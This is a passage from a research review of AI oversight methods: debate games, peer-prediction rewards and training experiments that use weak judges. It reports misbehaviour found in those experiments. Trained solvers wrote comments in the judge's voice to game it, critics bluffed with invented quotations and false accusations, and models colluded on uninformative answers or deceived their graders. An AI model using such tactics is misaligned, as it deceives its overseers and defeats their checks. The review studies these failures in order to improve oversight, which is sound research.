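Bob also uses the weights to pick a subclaim for the next round, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, he picks an error with probability at least 1/ρ, where ρ is now the limit on the sum of the weights. With six papers, he picks each equally often, and since at least two must be wrong if the conclusion is false, he finds an error at least a third of the time. He needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which papers are bad. With the ten intervals of the prime-number example, the sum would be 10, so Alice would lose immediately under a limit of 4.

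The two protocols use different kinds of equilibrium. In prover-estimator debate, how Bob should reply depends on what Alice does. If she tends to hide her errors in the first half of an argument, Bob learns to give low probabilities there. If she then moves her errors to the second half, his estimates are wrong in both halves, and she profits until he learns again. The players can keep adapting to each other in this way, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the newer protocol, Bob picks by the weights, which works equally well wherever the errors are. Honest play in this protocol is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does.

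This makes training easier because the reward favours the same behaviour throughout, even while the opponent still plays badly or keeps changing. In training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, the behaviour that the reward favours changes as the opponent learns. Hammond and Adam-Day describe the usual method, in which the player who replies learns much faster than the leader, so that it has nearly finished adapting before the leader changes again. The leader's updates should also account for how the other player will respond. Calculating that exactly is infeasible for large networks, and a common shortcut may fail to converge.

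Honesty is dominant only if Alice can divide her claim so that the sensitivity stays within the limit at every level, and can answer all the subclaims correctly. The human must also agree with her about how the subclaims support the conclusion and judge the last one correctly. If Alice knows the right answer but has only a delicate argument for it, she will lose by presenting that argument and might do better to invent sturdier evidence. A single debate may also catch a false answer so rarely that the losing debater's gamble becomes attractive again, in which case the debate must be repeated to deter it.

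## Rewarding models for agreeing with or informing one another

In the schemes described so far, a judge eventually decides whether an answer is convincing. Peer prediction removes that decision by rewarding a model when its answer helps predict other models' answers, so nobody needs to know the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to get honest feedback when nobody can verify it.

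### Why agreement is a poor reward

A simpler rule rewards models for agreeing. A 2023 scheme called the consensus game does this with one model that writes answers and another that marks them right or wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that the second model can gain by approving a false answer that it would otherwise mark wrong.

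Rewarding agreement also penalizes unusual findings. Suppose Bob and Chloe each read a research paper and say whether it is "flawed" or "sound". Each finds a flaw in 20% of papers. When one of them finds a flaw, the other finds one in the same paper 40% of the time, compared with 15% when the first finds none. If Bob finds a flaw, he expects Chloe to say "sound" 60% of the time, so a reward for agreeing would teach him to say "sound" too.

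### Paying for information

Peer prediction compares Chloe's answer with what a forecaster expected her to say. In *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* by Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), a third player, Alice, predicts Chloe's answer before and after seeing Bob's. Bob's reward is

ln Pr(Chloe's answer, given Bob's answer) − ln Pr(Chloe's answer).

He gains if his answer made Chloe's less surprising and loses if it made hers more surprising.

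| | Chloe says "flawed" | Chloe says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Bob says "flawed" | ln(0.40 / 0.20) = +0.69 | ln(0.60 / 0.80) = −0.29 |
| Bob says "sound" | ln(0.15 / 0.20) = −0.29 | ln(0.85 / 0.80) = +0.06 |

If Bob has found a flaw, he earns 0.10 on average by reporting it and loses 0.08 by hiding it. If he has found none, he earns 0.01 by saying so and loses 0.14 by inventing one. Bob now earns more by being honest even when he expects Chloe to disagree, because a rare answer earns more when she confirms it. The three models can take turns in the three roles. Alice's reward depends on how accurate her forecasts are.

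Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium if Alice, Bob and Chloe share the same beliefs about how their answers are related, and if Bob's finding changes what he expects Chloe to say. Bob also has to expect Chloe and Alice to be honest. The designer doesn't need to know any of the probabilities. Honesty here means reporting what one believes, so a sincere mistake earns as much as a correct answer if Chloe is likely to make the same mistake.

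### Equilibria that carry no information

If Chloe says "sound" about every paper, Bob's answer can't improve Alice's forecast, so he scores zero whatever he says. He may as well also say "sound" every time without reading the papers. Always saying "sound" is therefore another equilibrium, though honesty has a higher average reward, 0.028 per paper. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) reaches a similar result for a scheme in which forecasters bet in turn. The scheme can't remove the uninformative equilibria, but it can reduce the reward in them to zero for everyone after the first forecaster.

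The 2005 mechanism lacked this protection. The designer had to know the probabilities and used them to turn Bob's answer into a forecast of Chloe's, with a 40% chance that she would say "flawed" if Bob said "flawed" and a 15% chance if he said "sound". A proper scoring rule then scored the forecast against her actual answer. Under the quadratic rule used in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016), honest players in the example would earn 0.70 on average, and players who always said "sound" would earn 0.96.

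People do find such shortcuts. Schoenebeck and Yu cite an online experiment in which participants coordinated on the best-paid report. Kong and colleagues add that the participants were honest more often when they received a flat fee, although the task took little effort and nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium. Kong and colleagues also show how to choose the scoring rule for questions with two possible answers so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other.

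A group can also gain by colluding while everyone else stays honest. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) works through a case in which 40 of 100 agents deviate together. Under the 2005 rule, even ten of 100 models reading papers would gain slightly by agreeing to say "sound" every time.

One kind of dishonest equilibrium remains after every repair. If Bob and Chloe both swap the two words and Alice knows it, their answers carry as much information as honest answers would and earn the same reward. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that, for a large class of mechanisms in which the designer doesn't know the probabilities, honesty can never earn a strictly higher reward than such a relabelling.

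These results also assume that Alice updates her probabilities as the others' behavior changes. If she is a fixed model that keeps using the original probabilities, Bob and Chloe can each earn 0.69 per paper, about 25 times the honest average, by calling every paper flawed, and neither gains by stopping. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold if the players are trained without also updating the forecaster.

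### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied Schoenebeck and Yu's formula to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer a question at length. A smaller model, the expert, measures how much reading one answer raises the probability it assigns to another. Every participant plays both Bob's role and Chloe's, and its score is its average reward as Bob.

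For the training experiment, the researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The scores came from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and did so better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

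The same training barely changed a Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive, so the experiment is evidence that the score can restore honesty, but not that it can make an honest model more accurate. The expert was also fixed, and Qiu and colleagues prepared all the answer pairs before training, so the model could not discover answers that exploit a fixed expert, such as calling every paper flawed.

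Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell honest participants from deceptive ones when both were the same model given different instructions. A direct judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap between the participants and the expert widened, even when the participants were more than 100 times larger. They explain that a weak expert has to rely on Bob's answer to predict Chloe's, so Bob's honesty matters more than it does to a strong expert, which can predict Chloe's answer without help. The trend also held for a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback rather than instructions.

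A stronger expert can make the scores worse. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24, so a capable, trustworthy judge remains the better choice where one exists. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a problem because many of the questions that need such a scheme have no answer key, unlike those in mathematics.

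Deceptive participants can also outscore honest ones if there are enough of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues call guarantees against collusion an open problem.

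Their theory does cover honest participants with different beliefs, provided there are enough of them. Let ε be the most that anyone can gain by lying, A the number of possible answers, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. Let B be a bound on how strongly one answer can bear on another plus how far the participants' beliefs can differ. The guarantee then holds if there are at least

(16B / ε) · ln(B / ε + A / δ)

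participants and as many experts. With B = 1, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 5%, that makes about 720 of each. The training experiment had four participants and one expert. Smaller groups may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't show it.

Chen and colleagues do without the separate expert. Several different models mark a batch of answers right or wrong, and each earns a reward based on how its marks relate to those of every other marker. Suppose two markers both accept six of ten answers, both reject three and disagree on one. Their score is the number both accept times the number both reject, minus the number only the first accepts times the number only the second accepts, or 6 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 18. A marker that accepts everything always scores zero, because it never rejects an answer, with or without the other marker, so both products are zero.

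The scheme computes this number for two halves of the batch and multiplies the results. A marker that reverses all its verdicts turns 18 into −18 in both halves, so the product stays the same and the marker gets the same reward as an honest one. Chen and colleagues prevent this by keeping each marker's behaviour close to its starting point, which assumes that the markers start out honest. They report accuracy more than 10% higher than with existing methods. The scheme adjusts the probabilities of the markers' verdicts and doesn't train the underlying models.

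### Copies that read one another's answers

In multi-agent debate, copies of a model exchange whole solutions instead of scores, revise their answers and then vote. Two methods from 2026 train models for this kind of discussion.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and earns +1 for each correct one and −1 for each wrong one. The method then picks two of the solutions, for instance one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both and writes new solutions, which are rewarded in the same way. The next table compares this method with ordinary training on the same problems, using the average accuracy, in percent, of a vote among five copies of the model on four mathematics tests.

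| Model size | Ordinary training, before discussion | Ordinary training, after | Self-debate training, before | Self-debate training, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| 4 billion | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| 8 billion | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Discussion barely helped the models with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues explain this with a theoretical model in which reading other answers does not, by itself, change a copy's expected belief in the right answer. In their theory, that belief can rise only if the copy can tell good reasoning from bad.

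Adding copies helps less than their number suggests because their answers are correlated. Liu and colleagues bound the error of a majority vote by treating N copies whose answers have correlation ρ as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five copies are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and seven to 1.75, and the equivalent number stays below two however many copies are added. The correlation also rises during the discussion, since the copies read the same texts. On three of the four tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

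Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) give the copies different jobs in *MADA-RL*. Three generators solve a problem, and three critics read the solutions and write their own. A critic earns 2 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus twice the share of generators that were right, plus a small bonus for brevity. If one of the three generators was right, a correct critic gets about 1.3 points before the bonus and a wrong one about −0.7. If all three were right, a correct critic gets 0 and a wrong one −2.

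This rule is meant to reward critics for correcting the generators, but the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the critic's answer, so a correct answer always earns 2 points more than a wrong one. That may be why the rule made little difference. Accuracy was 41.9% with it and 41.1% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. The untrained model reached 39.9% with the same six roles. One generator and one critic reached 39.3%, and two of each reached 41.0%. Pulici and colleagues have not compared the method with a plain vote that uses the same amount of computing.

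Both methods base their rewards on mathematics problems with known answers, so neither solves the problem of a weak judge. Without an answer key, the designer could reward copies for matching the majority, but this has the same weakness as the consensus game. A weaker model could grade the answers, but the copies might then learn which wrong answers it accepts, as happened in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

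### Leaving the arguments to somebody else

Members of a discussion may share an interest in the truth and still hold back. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Two debaters hold views on several propositions, and each argument rules out some combination of views. A debater whose combination is ruled out must switch to the nearest one left. At the end, each debater earns w points for every true belief and loses one point for every change of mind during the debate.

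When w is 2.5, the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if both made arguments that could unsettle their beliefs, but each gains by sticking to arguments whose premises and conclusions it already believes. At 4.5, one debater makes the unsettling arguments and the other relies on it to do so. At 9.5, their interests no longer conflict, although it is still an equilibrium for both to refuse to debate.

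Rewarding the debaters more for true beliefs can even make the pair less accurate. In a narrow range of w, neither debater has a stable best strategy, so each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. The more one debater is rewarded for true beliefs, the more often the other must choose arguments that work against that goal.

Handfield and colleagues model only pairs, but the temptation to leave the work to others should grow with the group. The volunteer's dilemma, a standard game, gives a rough idea of this effect. Every member gains b if at least one member points out an error, and whoever does so loses c. In the symmetric equilibrium of a group of N, nobody speaks up with probability (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If c is a fifth of b, the error goes unmentioned 4% of the time in a pair, 9% in a group of three and 17% in a group of ten.

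Nothing discourages a language model from changing its answer unless the reward does, as a penalty for length can. But self-debate training also doesn't reward models for helping one another. It rewards a first solution for being correct, but not for making its reasoning easy for the other copies to check.

### What the players gain by giving up the contest

None of these rewards depends on beating a rival, so a model with a weak answer has no reason to gamble on a lie.

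A player rewarded this way also has less reason to look for flaws. Suppose Bob finds an error so subtle that he is sure Chloe will miss it. In two-player debate he could win by explaining it to the judge. In the example above, he would lose 0.29 by saying "flawed" and gain 0.06 by saying "sound". Qiu and colleagues' partial answer is that a better-informed player can often predict where others will go wrong. If Bob may write freely, he can explain the error and add that most readers will overlook it, which makes Chloe's "sound" easier to predict. This works only if the expert understands him, and the experts that did best in Qiu and colleagues' experiments were small.

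Shared mistakes also raise the reward. Suppose Bob and Chloe are copies of one model and overlook the same flaws, so that when one finds a flaw, the other does too 90% of the time. Each still flags 20% of papers, but the average reward for honesty rises from 0.028 to 0.34, even if they find no more real flaws. Using different models makes shared mistakes less likely, and Qiu and colleagues found the same advantage for small experts when the participants came from three model families. But different models may also differ in strength, which self-play was supposed to prevent.

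## What training experiments have found

A payoff rule determines which behaviour earns reward, but only an experiment can show what a model learns from it. Most experiments on judged debate involve no training. They instruct existing models to argue and measure how often a judge picks the right answer. This tests whether a debate informs the judge, but not what debaters would say after thousands of rounds of training to win the judge's vote.

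### From search to training

In the 2018 digit game, Irving and colleagues trained only the judge. The two players chose their pixels by tree search, which tries out many continuations and favours those that lead to a win. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four pixels, a gain of 37 points, compared with about 30 points when it saw six. These results show that good honest moves existed on most images, but not that a network would learn to find them.

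Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that training language models to debate made judges significantly more accurate. A model debated copies of itself over reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and learned from its better and worse speeches. Training a model to be persuasive in consultancy, where it argues for an answer and nobody replies, did not make the judge more accurate. The researchers assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment could not test whether debate teaches a model to choose true answers.

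### Training against a model judge

Kenton and colleagues ran that test in August 2026. They trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge alone solved about 66% of the mathematics problems. The model began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The solver chose its own answer, and both the solver and the critic learned throughout.

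| Source of the reward | Roles trained | Training runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge reads the solution | Solver | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge reads the solution and a critique | Solver and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| A program compares the answer with the reference | Solver | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point accuracy gap between training with the judge-only reward and training with reference answers, or about 45%. Accuracy soon fell from its peak without a critic but stayed near it for much longer with one. This difference matters more in practice, because a developer who lacks reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

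The solver trained without a critic learned to write comments in the judge's voice. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to do this, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

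The 45% figure is less certain than it looks, because the reference-answer accuracy comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate also took longer to train. Only half of each batch went to training the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. Using a separate network for each role would have doubled the memory needed.

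They also tested for cycling, in which debaters forget how to beat old strategies, by matching each role against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the solver for about the first 40%. After that, the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. Because the opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, the test could have missed a slower cycle.

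### What the critic learned

These results depended on keeping the critiques short. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

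The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped. It also learned to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. These quibbles occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning votes outweighed this instruction, since a critic that concedes can't win any.

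A critic facing a correct solution is in the same position as Irving's losing debater. Kenton and colleagues made bluffing easier by barring the judge from reasoning privately and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it.

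These bluffs may not be gambles, however. If a weak judge usually believes invented quotations, bluffing improves the critic's average result and would be rewarded under any payoff rule based on that judge's verdicts. Telling such bluffs from gambles would require comparing how the judge's scores vary after bluffs and after honest objections to the same solution. Kenton and colleagues did not make this comparison.

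With the weaker judge, allowing the solver a rebuttal made it nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals did not help with the normal judge. Even where they helped, the solver filled them with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic because a deployed system would give users only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues a case regardless of guilt. The scheme works as long as the critic's objections hurt wrong answers more than right ones. In a separate experiment, the critic improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, but it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for that alone.

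Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the game could correct a model that started out trying to mislead. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and its accuracy was low at first. Training brought it back to nearly the same peak as before, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The solver without a critic also recovered under the normal judge, but later learned to exploit that judge. They call this a mild test, because an instruction is probably much easier to overcome than a goal a model has acquired in training.

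Debate training can also make exploitation worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suspect this happened because the mathematics problems were too easy for the model, which led the experimenters to limit its reasoning. The two experiments also differ in their models and training methods, so this explanation remains a guess.

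### Whether the critic has to learn too

Self-play requires the opponent to improve along with the learner. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested how much this matters in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Instead of changing a model's weights, the group had it produce many attempts and selected those that the judge liked best:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
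2. A weaker model judges every pair and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. To imitate a stronger critic, the researchers draw several critiques of a solution and keep the one that lowers this probability most.
4. To imitate a stronger solver, they draw several solutions and keep the one that does best against the critic from step 3.
5. They check whether the selected solution is actually correct.

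Drawing more solutions in step 4 substitutes for training the solver, and drawing more critiques in step 3 substitutes for training the critic. The researchers can vary the two separately, which is hard to do in training.

When the judge saw only solutions, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more convincing but less accurate on programming problems and formal proofs. Adding a critique largely corrected this. A rebuttal helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. The extra text does not fully explain the gains, because debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, though not on the proofs, than a lone solver allowed as much text for its reasoning as the longest debates used.

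Strengthening the critic by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy as using an ordinary critique. With 28 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Each question with rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500.

One programming problem shows how selection can find a stronger critique. A walker moves at random on a tree with N arms of length M, and the program has to compute the expected number of steps to visit every point. The proposed formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), gives the correct answer of 20 for the sample input with two arms of length two. A weak critique contained no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave the case of two arms of length one, for which the formula wrongly gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

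The stronger critique gave the answer as 4, but the correct answer is 5. The walker takes one step to the first endpoint, one step back, and then three more on average to reach the other endpoint. The critique was right that the formula was wrong, but its arithmetic was faulty. The judge might have believed an equally confident counterexample to a correct formula.

In a follow-up analysis, one researcher separated two effects of using more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest one added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. A designer who adds critics could therefore get the benefit of averaging without making them compete.

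The result seems to conflict with an early finding by Kenton and colleagues that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. They concluded that the two roles must learn together. Allowing draws did not help either.

The difference may arise because training can produce a trick that works on every problem, such as writing comments in the judge's voice, while selecting among ten solutions to one problem can't. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, ways of fooling the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A trained solver can also learn the habits of a fixed critic, as Irving's Go program learned to beat an opponent of fixed strength. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method doesn't capture learning across questions.

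But Kenton and colleagues used separate models as their fixed critics, and these may have failed because they were poor critics. To settle this, researchers could freeze the critic partway through a successful debate run, then compare a new solver trained against it with one whose critic keeps learning.

### How much a debate helps the judge

The accuracy of the judge's verdicts limits how well training can work, and several experiments have measured that accuracy without training any debaters. Elasky and colleagues compared critics with consultancy and scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. A critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of their five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two.

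Most of the gain came from judges accepting wrong answers less often. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. This is useful for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, whereas failing to reward a right answer only slows learning. Rebuttals helped in the training runs with a weakened judge but not here, perhaps because no critic here had learned to bluff. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds mathematics problems and finds that debate helps only if the weaker judge is above a certain level of ability.

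Human judges may benefit more from debate than weaker AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific developments. Roughly half of the human judges started with a false belief about these developments. The debates raised the share of correct human judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single advocate argued for one answer (consultancy), the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that debates about COVID-19 raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% and did better than consultancy.

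Results for model judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The more capable models may already have known many of the facts, leaving the debaters little to teach them.

Rhetoric can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to help write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side used a device such as jargon, a logical fallacy or length. The researchers showed each of 369 people one debate. The devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four devices had a significant effect on its own. The researchers kept a debate with one of these devices only if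 the device had changed at least one model judge's verdict, so 8.6 points may overstate the effect of rhetoric in general. But it may understate what a debater trained against human judges could achieve.

A judge's apparent opinions can influence the debaters as well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, report that models tended to defend the position that suited the judge's described persona over the one they had previously believed. The models argued more persuasively for what they believed, which favours honesty, but in pairwise comparisons, arguments against their beliefs were rated higher for quality. Sequential debates also strongly favoured the second speaker, so an experiment that ignores speaking order may mistake that advantage for skill.

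### More judges

A jury could make verdicts more reliable. Weighting votes by confidence worked best for the human juries in "Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not", but discussion did not reliably help. People in the discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after watching a debate and 62.2% of the time after then discussing it.

Discussion can make model juries less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to give in to the majority, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. In three-member juries that did not need a consensus, the rates were 25.8% and 17.7%. In juries of seven judges drawn from different models, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so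 the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

A game with two debaters and seven judges keeps the guarantees that a third debater would remove. The extra judges change only the accuracy and predictability of the verdict.

### Changing the contest by instruction

Researchers have also changed how debaters compete, mostly by telling them what to aim for. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in other models' answers. They told each pair to persuade a judge, to reach agreement, or to cooperate by supplying missing evidence and conceding good points. They scored the results by F2, which counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms. In four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone. On average, only cooperative debate beat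 the better model working alone.

Their mathematical explanation is that a contest between persuaders can have an equilibrium in which the debaters' statements carry no information. They conclude that cooperation is at least as good as competition. But they compare competitive debate at its worst equilibrium with cooperative debate at its best. They also define the cooperative debaters' goal as telling the judge as much as possible about the right answer, a reward that a training program can't compute without an answer key.

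Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, report a similar advantage. They had models identify exactly where they disagreed, examine the evidence and either agree or isolate the remaining point of dispute. Weaker model judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. But training may override an instruction to cooperate, as it did for the critic that Kenton and colleagues told to be honest.

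Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, come closest to varying the number of competing debaters. They told groups of models that only one could win and that the platform would remove the loser. Another model rated each contribution for boasting, alarmist language, insults and flattery. The table shows these ratings (higher means more such behaviour) and the accuracy or factuality of the answers, from 0 to 1.

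| Group | Search questions: accuracy | Search questions: behaviour | Research proposals: factuality | Research proposals: behaviour | Persuasive essays: factuality | Persuasive essays: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, no contest | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Four models, one winner | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| Ten models, one winner | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

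The threat of removal made the four models boast more and get more wrong. Increasing the group from four models to ten reduced boasting on all three tasks. The experiment doesn't test contest theory's opposite prediction, that contestants take more risks when a single winner comes from a larger field. The six added models may simply boast less, and there was no group of ten without a contest for comparison. Boasting also isn't the same as risking a lie, and no model learned from the outcome.

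### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained more than two debaters on a judge's verdicts, or measured whether debaters take more risks when they are losing. The main experiments that trained debaters, optimised them or changed their incentives compare as follows.

| Experiment | How the debaters adapted | Did the opponent adapt? | Number of debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
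| Irving and colleagues, digit game | Search | Yes | 2 |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training | Yes | 2 |
| Kenton and colleagues | Training | Yes | 2 |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among attempts | In some conditions | 2 |
| Chen, Niu and colleagues | Instructions only | No | 2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Instructions only | No | 4 or 10 |

Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have also trained models on prover-estimator debate, which has two players as well.

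*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how to measure risk-taking by the losing side. In the experiment, 341 people repeatedly chose between safe development and an unsafe option that was faster and paid better but carried a private risk. The experimenters recorded each participant's position in the race at every choice and found that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Debate experiments usually record only the final verdict.

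A similar experiment on debate could work as follows:

1. Copies of one model debate questions about a text that the judge can't see. Each chooses its own answer, and all speak at the same time, in two rounds.
2. A fixed judge gives every debater a score. The total length of the debate stays the same however many debaters there are, so that the judge always reads the same amount.
3. A program turns the scores into rewards. Different training runs reward the top one of two, three or five debaters, the top two of three, or the top four of five. In a further set of runs, each debater's reward is its own score minus the average of the others.
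4. Before the second round, the experimenters estimate each debater's chance of winning by having an untrained copy of the model finish the debate many times in its place.
5. They then sample several second speeches from the trained debater and count those that contain an invented quotation, which a program can check against the text.

Kenton and colleagues already train their model by sampling several responses to the same unfinished debate, so adding the fifth step to a similar training program would take little extra work.

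The main result would be how the rate of invented quotations varies with a debater's chance of winning. If Irving is right about why debaters lie, those who are behind should invent quotations most often. If contest theory carries over to debate, invented quotations should become more common as debaters are added when only the top debater is rewarded, and less common when all but the last win. If leading and trailing debaters invent quotations equally often, the more likely cause is that the judge believes the quotations, and changing the number of winners would not fix that.

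The experiment would need about 700 independent debates per condition to distinguish a 10% rate of invented quotations from a 15% rate by the usual statistical standards. It would also need several training runs for each rule, because debates from the same run share the quirks of one network.

A cheaper first version of the experiment could borrow Arcadia Alignment's method. With 50 possible second speeches for each of three debaters, there are 125,000 combinations to judge but only 150 speeches to write. Judging them would cost around $8 per question at the rate Arcadia Alignment reports, if the debates were of similar length. The experimenters could then apply every payoff rule to the same scores and see whether rewarding only the top debater favours more speeches with invented quotations than rewarding the top two. This would show what each rule encourages debaters to do, but not which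 new tricks they would learn in training.
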